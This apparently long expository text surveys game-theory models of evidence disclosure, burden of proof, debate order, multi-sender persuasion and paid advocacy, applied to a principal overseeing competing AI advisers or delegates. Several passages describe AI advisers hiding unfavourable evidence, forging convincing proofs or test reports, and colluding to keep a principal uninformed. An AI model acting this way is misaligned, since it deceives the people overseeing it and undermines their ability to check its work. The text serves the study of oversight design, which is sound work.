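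In their example, a fifth of all studies give a value of 9 and the rest give 4, so the correct answer is 5. The camp that wants a high answer shows only nines, and its opponent shows only fours. If both camps fill the same amount of space, the judge sees equal numbers of each and arrives at 6.5, although neither camp has lied. Cao and Sun propose giving every study its own slot before anyone knows the results, and leaving the slot empty if the owner withholds the study. The first camp then fills a fifth of its slots and the second fills four fifths, so the record is 20 per cent nines and 80 per cent fours, with an average of 5.

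Equal exposure of this kind gives the right answer in the limit even when the evidence is lopsided, provided that both camps draw on the same population of studies, but it may fail if they don't. If a camp can move all its unused space to its favourite findings, only the most extreme studies appear, and the verdict no longer responds to the truth. A hearing that gives two AI advocates the same number of words looks closer to this version than to the one with fixed slots, because each can use all its words on its best piece of evidence. However, Cao and Sun's judge is an extreme case because it doesn't correct for selection at all, while they cite earlier experiments as evidence that people do correct for it, but too little.

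### Who should lose when nobody proves anything

Unravelling also fails if the agency might really have no survey. Nobody can prove that they know nothing, so an agency with bad news can pass for one with no news. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied this problem with a model in which an arbitrator decides how much a defendant must pay a plaintiff, based only on their submissions. According to Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, each side in the equilibrium of Shin's model reports only the facts that favour it. Shin concludes that the arbitrator should count silence more heavily against the side more likely to have had evidence. That side carries the burden of proof, which means that it loses if nobody proves anything.

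Suppose a proposal is good or bad with equal odds. The delegate wants the minister to approve it and can prove a good proposal good with probability 0.9. A rival wants her to refuse it and can prove a bad one bad with probability 0.3. Neither can prove anything false. If both are silent, there are two possibilities. The proposal may be good and the delegate without proof, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Or it may be bad and the rival without proof, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The chance that the proposal is good is therefore

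0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

A sceptical judge refuses a proposal unless she sees proof that it is good. She errs only when a good proposal comes without proof, which happens 5 per cent of the time. Removing the rival changes nothing, because she would have refused every proposal that the rival could have shown to be bad. A credulous judge, who approves unless someone shows her a fault, errs 50 per cent of the time without the rival and 35 per cent with it. In this example, a less-informed rival helps only the credulous judge, and even then she errs seven times as often as a sceptical judge who hears only the delegate.

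The table shows what happens as the rival becomes better informed and the delegate's chance stays at 0.9.

| Rival's chance of proving a bad proposal bad | Chance the proposal is good after silence | Errors if the judge refuses after silence | Errors if she approves after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.09 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 5% | 35% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% |
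| 0.95 | 0.67 | 5% | 2.5% |

The burden of proof should move to the rival once the rival is the better informed of the two advocates. Until then, a better-informed rival narrows the gap between the credulous judge and the sceptical one by helping only the credulous judge.

This result assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that refusing a good proposal is eight times as bad as approving a bad one. After silence from the delegate alone, the odds are ten to one that the proposal is bad, so the judge should still refuse it. After silence from both advocates, the odds are only seven to one, so she should approve it. Her expected loss falls from 0.40 to 0.35, where approving a bad proposal counts as a loss of 1. So a less-informed rival can help a sceptical judge, but only when its silence changes her decision.

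The judge also has to know roughly how well informed each side is. Suppose the delegate can prove a good proposal 90 per cent of the time, but she believes the figure is 20 per cent. After silence she will conclude that the proposal is slightly more likely to be good than bad, and approve it. Her error rate is then 35 per cent, when it could have been 5. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the true figure is 20 per cent and she believes it is 90, she refuses after silence and errs 40 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent under the best rule. A principal is likely to misjudge a delegate more capable than she is, since she cannot easily tell what it should have been able to prove. In this example, it is safer for her to assume that it could have proved a good deal.

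However the judge interprets silence, she cannot recover evidence that neither side has. If the delegate's chance of having evidence is only 0.3, the same as the rival's, silence leaves the odds even and the judge errs 35 per cent of the time whichever rule she follows. The example takes these chances as given, but in practice they depend on what each side spends on looking for evidence.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that a hearing between two parties is strictly better than an arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the hearing can make use of the burden of proof. In the example above, the two advocates' chances of having proof, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6. An investigator who discovers the truth with probability 0.6, whichever side it favours, has to guess in the remaining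 cases and errs 20 per cent of the time. The judge in the hearing errs only 5 per cent of the time, because she can count silence against the side that would probably have had proof. She would do just as well with the delegate alone, so the advantage in this example comes from allocating the burden correctly, not from the contest. In an earlier version of the paper (1997), Shin found increasing marginal returns to improving one party's information, which suggests that a principal may gain more from one very well-informed advocate than from two moderately informed ones.

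### Whether a rival makes the delegate more forthcoming

A rival might also help by pushing the delegate to disclose more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied this in a model where each adviser may or may not hold evidence and the advisers' evidence is independent given the truth. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each adviser discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, so the judge gains only the rival's evidence. This is because each adviser wants its own message to leave the judge with the most favourable opinion possible, and a second adviser does not change which message does that.

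This changes when showing evidence is expensive, as when a firm must pay lawyers to sort and redact its files. An adviser may then stay silent even though the judge will think too little of its case, because correcting her is not worth the money. If there is a rival, the adviser expects the rival's evidence to move the judge, on average, towards what the adviser believes to be true. Silence then does the adviser less harm, so it discloses less. Kartik and colleagues show that the judge can end up worse off with a rival than without one, even when the two advisers have opposite biases.

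An adviser may instead risk a penalty for hiding evidence. In 2015 the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. An adviser takes this kind of risk because silence leaves the judge with an opinion too favourable to the adviser. A rival's evidence would tend to correct that opinion, so the adviser gains less from hiding evidence and discloses more. In this case an additional adviser always helps the judge. These results suggest that a principal who sets AI advocates against each other should make disclosure easy and penalise any concealment she later discovers.

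### Refuting a claim instead of proving it

Proving a claim in full can take a lot of evidence. Suppose the agency wants to repair 400 bridges out of 1,000, and showing that they all need work would mean opening 400 files. The minister can instead ask the agency for a list and let the treasury, which knows the condition of every bridge, open one file. If that file shows that a bridge on the list is sound, she funds nothing. Otherwise she funds the whole list. The treasury cannot refute an honest list, but the agency gets no funding if it includes a sound bridge. The agency also doesn't want to leave out a bridge that needs work, so the minister gets the right list after reading at most one file.

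Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, worked out when such rules lead the decision-maker to full and correct conclusions even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. In their games, informed speakers with their own interests take turns and can prove only some of what they say. If she knows only that their preferences conflict, surprisingly little provability is enough. As Glazer and Rubinstein summarise the result, she can believe one party unless the other refutes its claim. The minister in the bridge example therefore doesn't need to know how biased the agency is, which matters for a principal who is unsure what an AI delegate wants.

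The rule depends on the treasury catching false claims. If the treasury finds a sound bridge on a padded list only 30 per cent of the time, the agency will be honest only if it loses more than 2⅓ times as much when caught as it gains when undetected. The minister must also be willing to carry out the threat. Most of the bridges on a padded list may be unsafe, which would make her reluctant to do so, and an agency that expects her to relent will add a few sound ones.

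### Why the order of reply matters

Glazer and Rubinstein study a judge with too little time to hear all the evidence. In their model, five facts of equal weight each favour one side or the other, and the judge wants to rule for the side with at least three. Both debaters know all five facts. A debater can prove any fact that favours it but can say nothing else. The judge can hear only two arguments, so she has to choose who speaks, in what order, and how she will rule after each pair of arguments. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead to the wrong ruling.

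If only the delegate speaks and can win by proving any two favourable facts, it wins wrongly in the ten combinations where it has exactly two. A better rule requires the delegate to prove two of the first three facts or both of the last two. A delegate with three favourable facts always has such a pair, and this rule leads to only four mistakes. If the two sides each prove one fact simultaneously, the best rule leads to five mistakes. If the delegate goes first and the rival replies, the best rule leads to three.

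Under one such rule, the reply that defeats the delegate depends on what the delegate has proved.

| Fact the delegate proves | Facts with which the rival can defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the delegate proves fact 1. The rival will answer with fact 2 if it can, since no other reply wins, and otherwise with the first fact in its favour. The judge can therefore infer that any facts the rival skipped favour the delegate. If the rival answers with fact 4, facts 1, 2 and 3 favour the delegate, which gives the delegate a majority. If the rival answers with fact 3, facts 1 and 2 favour the delegate, and the chance that at least one of the remaining two also does is 0.75.

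This explains why Glazer and Rubinstein found that every optimal procedure has two facts for which the one raised first wins. Here, fact 3 does not count as an answer to fact 1, nor fact 1 as an answer to fact 3, although the two carry equal weight and neither bears on the other. A judge who added up the arguments without regard to their order would lose information.

Glazer and Rubinstein also asked students at Tel Aviv University which reply to an opponent they would find strongest. In one question, the opponent had quoted Tuesday's report in favour of one television channel, while Wednesday's and Thursday's reports both favoured the other. About 69 per cent of 58 students chose Wednesday's report as the reply, perhaps because skipping a day looks like an admission that its report was unfavourable. In another question, the opponent had shown that education had declined in Bangkok, and half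 of 38 students thought evidence from Manila a stronger reply than equally good evidence from Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. These were small informal surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein said more experiments were needed.

The best rule would be hard to use because it is arbitrary and the judge and both debaters have to know it. Glazer and Rubinstein considered a rule that people could state in ordinary words, in which the five facts are evidence from five cities, two of them in the Far East. A debater must answer evidence from one Far Eastern city with evidence from the other, and evidence from any of the remaining three cities with evidence from another of those three. This rule leads to seven mistakes, more than the best rule with a single speaker, so allowing a reply does not always reduce mistakes.

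A small change in what the debaters may say removes every mistake. The delegate names three facts that it claims are in its favour, without proving them, and the rival wins only if it can prove that one of them is not. A delegate with three favourable facts can always name them safely, and a delegate with fewer must include a false claim, which the rival will disprove. At most one proof is needed. This procedure works like the bridge list, and it does better than any exchange of evidence allowed in Glazer and Rubinstein's main model. However, the rival must still know all five facts.

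### Forged proofs and proofs the judge cannot read

Even a sceptical judge can benefit from a less-informed rival if the delegate can forge proofs. In the earlier example, the delegate can prove that a good proposal is good with probability 0.9. If the delegate can also produce a convincing fake proof for a fifth of bad proposals, the sceptical judge's error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Suppose a rival cannot forge proofs but can prove 30 per cent of bad proposals bad, whether or not the delegate has forged a proof. The judge can then side with the rival whenever their proofs conflict, which lowers her error rate to 12 per cent. If the rival can forge too, the judge knows that one of two conflicting proofs is fake, but not which.

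Communication can survive forgery if forgery is costly enough. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models two equally informed senders with conflicting interests who report at the same time or in private and pay a cost to misreport. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways of consulting such senders when the cost depends on the size of the lie. It concludes that consulting agents with opposed interests in turn and in public is the only procedure that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. The cost of lying makes a large difference, since Krishna and Morgan found that with cheap talk, where lying has no cost, advisers who speak once in turn never reveal everything. A more capable AI delegate can probably fabricate a convincing test report with less effort, which would weaken this protection as the principal's need for it grows.

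A genuine proof that the judge cannot follow has the same effect as silence. If she recognises only half of the delegate's genuine proofs and refuses in all other cases, her error rate rises from 5 to 27.5 per cent. The rival cannot reduce it, since it can only give her more reasons to refuse. A judge swayed by style can instead mistake a confident argument that proves nothing for a proof, which lets the delegate forge proofs freely.

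Refutation reduces what the judge has to read, since she needs to open only the file that the rival picks out. But the rival can't show every error with a single file. An engineering analysis, for example, may go wrong because it rests on a dozen assumptions that are each defensible but together badly misleading.

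## Models of advocates who commit in advance to how they will advise

An adviser can also bind itself before it learns the facts, as the roads agency would if it announced its rule for red warnings before surveying any bridges. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out when such a commitment lets one party change another's decision. The sender first chooses a rule for what it will reveal in each possible state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, sees what it produces and draws the correct conclusion from both. An AI model's fixed weights, the numbers that determine its answers, bind it in a similar way.

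Suppose that 30 per cent of proposals are good and that the minister loses as much by approving a bad one as by refusing a good one. Without advice she refuses them all and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. An agency that wants every proposal approved can commit to recommending all the good ones and three sevenths of the bad ones. Half of its recommendations are then good, so she has no reason to refuse them, and she approves 60 per cent of all proposals. That is twice as many as are good, and she is still wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the advice has not helped her.

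### When a second sender adds information

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, use the same figures for a prosecutor and a judge, then add a defence lawyer. In their model, a sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it, so an outcome cannot be an equilibrium if some sender would prefer a more informative one. If the treasury wants every proposal refused, it gains by exposing the bad ones the agency recommends, which cuts approvals from 60 per cent to 30, and full revelation is the only equilibrium in this case.

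Whether competition makes senders reveal more depends on what each is able to reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that the effect of competition is ambiguous unless each sender can bring about any more informative outcome by itself, whatever the others reveal. When this condition holds, competition never leads to a less informative outcome than the senders would have agreed on together, whatever their preferences. The condition fails if each sender has its own noisy source, or if each can speak only about its own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) covers rivals who each disclose the quality of their own proposal. They reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

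Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is limited. With two or more senders, full revelation is always one equilibrium, even if all of them would rather reveal nothing, because none can hide what another shows. But if they share an interest in secrecy, there can be other equilibria. When two equilibria can be ranked by how much they reveal, every sender likes the less informative one at least as much as the other. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two lawyers dispute whether interrogators obtained a confession legally, and both want to keep terrorists from learning how interrogators work. The example's formula implies that if the lawyers put a weight of 16 on this shared concern, the judge may end up only 75 per cent sure whether the confession was legal. At a weight of 4, she would always learn the answer.

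More senders can also leave the receiver worse off. Either of two advisers with identical interests, acting alone, might reveal the fact that matters most to her. Together they can both end up revealing a minor fact instead, though both would have preferred to hide it. Neither can keep the minor fact hidden while the other reveals it, and once it is out, neither gains by adding the important fact.

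### Advisers whose biases average out

Exact opposition is a lot to ask of the companies that sell AI advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, replace it with a weaker condition. Let u(a, y) be the principal's payoff from action a when the truth is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of adviser i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

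| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every action a and every state y.

In words, some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs matches the principal's to within ε, apart from a constant, though no single adviser's payoff has to be close to the principal's. The set of all weighted averages of the advisers' payoffs is called their *convex hull*.

The leading example is a doctor who consults AI advisers sponsored by drug makers. Suppose each patient needs either drug A or drug B, and prescribing the right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and to both advisers. Each adviser also gains 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

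| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | Adviser A's payoff | Adviser B's payoff | Average of the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each adviser prefers to sell its sponsor's drug even when the patient needs the other one. But the average in the last column always equals the doctor's payoff plus 1, so the condition holds with equal weights, c = −1 and ε = 0.

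Suppose that 60 per cent of patients need A. If neither adviser says anything useful, the doctor prescribes A to everyone, and the average payoffs are 0.6 for her, 2.6 for adviser A and 0.6 for adviser B. If either adviser revealed what each patient needs, the doctor would get 1, adviser A 2.2 and adviser B 1.8. Adviser B therefore gains by revealing, so silence is not an equilibrium. If adviser B instead persuaded her to prescribe B to most patients, adviser A would gain by revealing.

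The general argument starts from the fact that in any equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching to revealing everything. A weighted average of the advisers' payoffs therefore cannot rise after such a switch either. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the doctor's payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch can raise her payoff by at most 2ε. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore within 2ε of what she would get with full information.

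Now suppose both advisers gain 2 when the doctor prescribes A. Every weighted average of their payoffs then contains the same bonus for A. The best constant leaves ε = 1, and a guarantee to within 2 is useless when the doctor has only 1 at stake. If both advisers stay silent, each averages 2.6, and if either reveals the truth, both drop to 2.2. Silence is now an equilibrium in which 40 per cent of patients get the wrong drug, so a shared bias removes the guarantee that every equilibrium is good. Full revelation is still an equilibrium, because neither adviser could undo it alone, but both would prefer the silent one.

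The weights can cancel the advisers' biases even when more advisers favour one option than the other. If two advisers favour A and one favours B, weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half do this, so one dissenter is enough. If the bonus for B is smaller, giving more weight to the adviser who favours B restores the balance. This resembles Battaglini's result for cheap talk, where the direction of each adviser's bias mattered but its size hardly did.

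### Three versions of the guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three versions, which differ in how the principal uses the advisers.

In the simplest model, the decision-maker talks to all the advisers and draws the correct conclusion from everything she hears. The 2ε bound then holds if an adviser who shared her interests could lead her to the best action through conversation. This condition ensures that the outcome after a switch is the same whichever adviser switches, which is necessary for the proof to average over the advisers.

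Another version does not require that an adviser could lead the principal to exactly the best action. She reports her honest estimate of each action's value in every round, and at the end she chooses at random, favouring actions that look better, instead of always taking the one that looks best. The advisers' information and hers must also overlap, so that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The resulting bound has several extra error terms. For two possible actions, the formulas guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 95 per cent probability only after about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Even then the complete bound would guarantee nothing, though it is a worst case and real conversations may settle much sooner.

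In the most useful version, she tests every adviser and then relies only on the one whose advice serves her best on average. This version needs no assumption about how information is spread. If her outcome were more than 2ε worse than an aligned adviser could give her, any adviser could get her to choose it by switching to the aligned adviser's policy, and at least one would gain from the switch. The benchmark is the best outcome one aligned adviser could achieve through conversation, which may be worse than the outcome under full information. Unlike debaters rewarded only for winning, the advisers also care about what she decides when she doesn't choose them.

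### Tests with simulated advisers

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of imperfect advisers come close to a principal's values. They asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions, as an ordinary person relying on common sense would, and used its scores as the principal's values. They then had GPT-4.1 reword the instruction 100 times and used each rewording as a separate adviser. They repeated the test with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, using real viewers' average ratings as the principal's values.

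| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in squared error, best weighted average against best single adviser | about 52% | about 71% |
| The same, if the weights need not add up to 1 | about 52% | about 75% |
| Advisers given any weight in the second case | about 18 of 100 | about 26 of 100 |

The simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. Replacing the rewordings with distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, gave similar results. In a comparison of nine language models with people's answers to opinion surveys, weighted combinations also matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

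The advisers in these experiments gave scores when asked and were not trying to influence anyone, so the results are evidence about whether the condition might hold, not about how advisers with something to sell would behave. In the ETHICS test, one model played the principal and all the advisers, and rewordings of a single instruction are likely to produce answers scattered around those of the original. Competing companies may instead be biased in the same direction. The experiments also measured average error, while the condition as stated limits the largest error over every action and state. A panel can match the principal well on average and still share a serious bias on a few questions.

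To include strategic behaviour, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of small games with up to five or six advisers, in which the principal follows the adviser whose rule serves her best. Her payoff in the worst equilibrium never fell below the predicted bound. In some cases with ε above zero it equalled the bound, so no higher bound holds in general. Adding a second adviser raised her payoff significantly in most cases.

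The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as one of their payoff tables shows. In each of three states, a different action is best for the principal and gives her 0.92. That action gives one adviser, a different one in each state, 0.95 and the others 0.10. A safe action always gives her 0.78 and every adviser 0.70. No weights satisfy the condition, because each of three advisers would need more than 70 per cent of the total. Suppose the states are equally likely and only those three advisers compete. One of them offers the best action in the state where that action gives it 0.95 and the safe action otherwise, which raises its average payoff from 0.70 to 0.78. Another can win the principal back only by offering her the best action in two states, which it gains by doing. The last adviser then gains by offering the best action in all three. Competition therefore gives her 0.92, although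 the theorem guarantees almost nothing. But competition does not reliably help when the condition fails, according to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*.

### Many users with different aims

This model represents everyone with a single principal, although people who use the same AI system want different things from it. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to many users and ask whether a provider can give each user a different AI model.

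Suppose two rival hospitals face the same medical question. Each has a friendly AI provider that gains 1 when its own hospital treats a patient correctly and loses 2 when the rival hospital does. If a provider must release one model for both hospitals, useful advice to its own hospital also reaches the rival, and the provider loses 1 overall. Both providers therefore release uninformative models, and both hospitals suffer. If the providers can tailor their models to each hospital, each informs its own hospital and neither can stop the other from doing so.

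This example meets what Collina and colleagues call weak market alignment. Each provider's payoff splits into a separate part for each user, and for any given user, some combination of the providers' parts, with no negative weights, matches that user's own payoff. Under this condition and with personalised models, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned provider. With a single public model, there can be an equilibrium in which users learn essentially nothing. A guarantee for public models requires further assumptions and a stronger condition, which the hospitals' providers fail because they gain when a user does badly. A new user with unusual aims can also destroy a good outcome under public models, whereas existing users of personalised models keep their guarantee.

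They tested both conditions on the survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The weak condition held approximately, though some groups were harder to match than others. Errors under the strong condition were about 40 per cent larger. This is awkward for AI oversight because openly released models are the easiest for outsiders to inspect, but the guarantee is weakest for them.

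### Where the guarantees give way

These results depend mostly on commitment. Suppose the two medical advisers could say anything after seeing a patient's file, and the doctor could not check it. If adviser A says the patient needs treatment A and adviser B says treatment B, she has to prescribe something. Whichever treatment she sometimes chooses in such cases, the adviser who favors it gains by recommending it for patients who need the other. She therefore cannot learn the truth from them, even though their biases cancel exactly. Collina and colleagues accept that cheap talk, in which advisers make unverifiable claims without commitment, may become the better model as AI agents keep more memory and adapt over time. Provable evidence can sometimes replace commitment. Kamenica (2019) notes that the results are the same if a sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which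 verifiable findings to show.

The principal must also know the rules the advisers have committed to. A doctor can compare advisers by how patients recover, but a minister who never finds out whether a closed bridge was unsafe has no such record. A capable adviser could serve her well on everything she can check and badly on the rest.

For competition to help, advisers must also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when two thirds of defendants are guilty. The lawyers' payoffs add up to hers. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer's advice leads her to acquit all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. She then errs in a third of cases, as she would by convicting everyone. Consulting several AI systems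 may therefore bring none of the benefit of competition if their developers built each one without regard to the others.

The guarantees also assume that the advisers make no deals with each other. In the medical table, a deal could not benefit both advisers, because their combined payoff is highest when the doctor knows the truth. Suppose instead that the maker of A gains 4 from a sale and the maker of B gains 1. Weights of a fifth and four fifths still cancel the biases, so the theorem still applies. But when a patient needs B, silence that leads the doctor to prescribe A raises adviser A's payoff from 1 to 4 and lowers adviser B's from 2 to 0. Adviser A can pay adviser B anything between 2 and 3 to keep quiet, which leaves both better off.

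The advisers must also all have the relevant knowledge and be able to convey it. In the original model, every adviser has the same information. The extension to many users lets the providers' information differ, but guarantees only what a user could learn from information that all the providers share. If only the maker of A knows that its drug damages the liver, competition may not reveal this. Both papers also assume that the principal reasons perfectly. In practice, a more capable adviser might reveal everything it knows to a principal who cannot tell which action the information supports. Revealing it would then no longer win her business.

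Finally, the advisers' biases have to be spread around the principal's aims. The condition fails if there is a cheap generic drug that nobody sponsors, since both medical advisers would rather the doctor prescribed a branded one. Then ε is at least a half and the bound guarantees nothing, though each adviser would still gain by exposing the other's needless prescriptions. Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to match the principal's values but make random errors. With ten actions, ten states and equal weights, their formula requires about 415 independent advisers to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. If the errors have a common cause, as they may when developers train on similar data, no number of advisers is enough.

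## Models of advocates who are paid to find evidence

Someone has to find evidence before anyone can show or hide it, and searching takes money, time or computing power. A minister who cannot observe how hard an agency searches has to give it a reason to search. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, showed that hiring two partisans to find evidence can work better than hiring one impartial investigator.

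### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Suppose the minister can expand the road programme, cut it or leave it alone. She expands it if she sees evidence only for expanding, and cuts it if she sees evidence only for cutting. If she sees evidence for both or neither, she leaves it alone.

Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model's assumptions in *Sequential Advocacy*. The minister cannot see effort. She can see evidence, but nobody could verify it for a contract, so she can tie pay only to her decision. Pay cannot be negative. In the simplified version here, each search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the other.

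Let the agency look for evidence for expanding and receive w if she expands. If both it and the treasury search, the agency wins when it finds something and the treasury does not, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it does not search, it never wins. It therefore searches if

0.21w − 1 ≥ 0, or w ≥ 4.76.

With a reward of 4.76, its expected pay is 0.21 × 4.76 = 1. The treasury receives the same reward if the minister cuts, and also expects 1. The minister therefore expects to pay 2 in total, which just covers the cost of the two searches. An advocate that expected the other not to search would still have reason to search, because its own chance of winning would rise to 0.3.

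Now let one neutral investigator do both searches and receive w if she either expands or cuts. He gets the reward with probability 0.42 if he searches both sides and 0.3 if he searches one. He will search both sides only if

0.42w − 2 ≥ 0.3w − 1, or w ≥ 8.33, and

0.42w − 2 ≥ 0, or w ≥ 4.76.

The reward has to be 8.33 to meet both conditions, so his expected pay is 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5. The other search adds little to his chance of a reward because, if he finds evidence on both sides, the minister returns to the status quo. Beniers and colleagues note that two conflicting pieces of evidence are worth no more to him than none.

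If each search succeeds with probability x, an agent who searches both sides instead of one changes his chance of a reward from x to 2x(1 − x), a gain of x(1 − 2x). This gain is zero or negative when x is 1/2 or more, so in that range no reward can make him search both sides. Paying him for the status quo does not solve the problem, because he can get it by doing nothing.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected pay, two advocates | Expected pay, one neutral investigator |
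|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.5 or more | 2 | impossible |

A better investigator is therefore harder to motivate. Suppose evidence for each side exists 60 per cent of the time. An investigator who finds half of what exists has a success rate of 0.3, and one who finds nine tenths of it has a rate of 0.54. No payment will make the second investigator look at both sides, because his rate is above 1/2. A developer can easily increase an AI delegate's rewards in training, so the difference between a reward of 2 and one of 3.5 is unimportant, but a larger reward does not remove the limit at 1/2.

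Even the figure of 3.5 is too favourable to the neutral investigator, because it assumes that he commits to both searches before seeing any results. Suppose instead that he can look for expansion evidence first and then decide whether to do the second search. If he has found some, he continues only if the status quo pays him more than expansion does. If he has found none, he continues only if cutting pays more than the status quo. For him to continue in both cases, expansion must pay the least, and then he does better never to look for evidence in its favour.

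All of this assumes that the minister cannot pay for the evidence itself. If she could pay 3.33 for each piece, the neutral investigator would search both sides for an expected total payment of 2. *Partisan Advocates* still finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones in a model where contracts can also depend on the information provided.

### When searchers can hide what they find

If the neutral investigator finds evidence on both sides and can suppress one piece, he will, because he would lose his reward by showing both. He is therefore paid whenever he finds anything, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. A reward of 4.76 is then enough to make him search both sides, and his expected pay falls to 2.43. But in the 9 per cent of cases where he finds conflicting evidence, the minister changes a policy that she should have left alone.

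In this example, the two advocates have nothing to hide, because each looks only for evidence that helps its own cause. The ability to hide evidence therefore does less harm under advocacy than under neutrality. This advantage shrinks if the agency finds grounds to cut while looking for grounds to expand. The agency will suppress the grounds to cut, and a treasury that finds only half of the existing evidence will miss the rest.

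Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, reached a more mixed conclusion in a model where the judge may also have a bias that the principal cannot see. Opposed parties restrain a biased judge because an abusive ruling always gives one of them a reason to object, but each suppresses evidence unfavourable to its own side. A neutral investigator reports truthfully because his pay gives him no reason to do otherwise. Palumbo concluded that the principal should use opposed parties when a search is likely to succeed, and a neutral investigator with stricter rules for the judge when it is not. She also found that when effort cannot be observed and success is almost certain, two searchers cost more than one because they duplicate each other's work.

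Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that a sender who must reveal all its evidence has no incentive to collect any, because good and bad news cancel out on average. If the minister thinks a scheme is equally likely to be good or bad, proof is as likely to lower her confidence in it by 50 percentage points as to raise it by 50. An agency that cares only about her confidence would not pay to find that proof. Penalties for concealment, which made advisers more candid in the models of disclosure, can therefore also lead them to collect less evidence.

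### Searching in turn

An advocate who learns that its rival has already succeeded may give up. Beniers and colleagues studied this by giving each advocate two rounds of search. If evidence exists with probability 0.6 and a search finds existing evidence half the time, the chance of success is 0.3 in the first round. After a failure, it falls to 0.21 in the second, because the failure makes it less likely that there is anything to find.

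If the agency finds evidence in the opening round and the treasury hears of it, the treasury can no longer win cuts and can only restore the status quo. To keep it searching, the minister has to pay it 4.67 for the status quo. But a treasury that didn't search would often receive that payment too, so she has to offer 9.33 for a win. Her expected payment to the two advocates is 9.33 in total, although their searches cost only 3.4 on average.

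She can avoid most of the excess by letting the agency finish before the treasury starts. She then knows whether the agency has found evidence. If it has, she can reward the treasury for the status quo, and if it has not, she can reward it for cuts. The total falls to 4.2. European budget rounds often follow this order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for savings. The drawback is delay, or less searching if time is short.

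Beniers and colleagues' formulas give the same total of 4.2 if the advocates search at the same time but cannot submit evidence until the end. Keeping each advocate unaware of the other's progress thus saves as much as having them take turns, without the delay. This should be easier to arrange with two AI systems that cannot communicate than with two ministries.

Taking turns saves even more when the minister can only approve or refuse. She needs the treasury's search only if the agency has found something, so the expected cost of searching is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 instead of 2.

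### Advisers who search less because others are searching

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates have no stake in the decision until the minister gives them one. Many real advisers already have a stake, and the minister cannot set their pay. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies such experts, who choose how much to learn and then reveal or hide what they find. Each expert searches less when others are searching, whether their biases are similar or opposed. The principal can be better off with one biased expert than with two.

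Suppose a road scheme is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gains 1 for each percentage point of the minister's confidence that the scheme is good. An ordinary search is free and proves whether the scheme is good or bad half the time. A thorough search costs 6.5 and does so 70 per cent of the time. The agency hides proof that the scheme is bad, so the extra effort helps it only when the scheme is good and only a thorough search would prove it, which is 10 per cent of the time.

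If the agency is the only adviser and the minister expects it to search thoroughly, she is 23 per cent confident when it reports nothing. Proof would raise her confidence by 77 points, so the extra effort is worth 7.7 to the agency, and it searches thoroughly.

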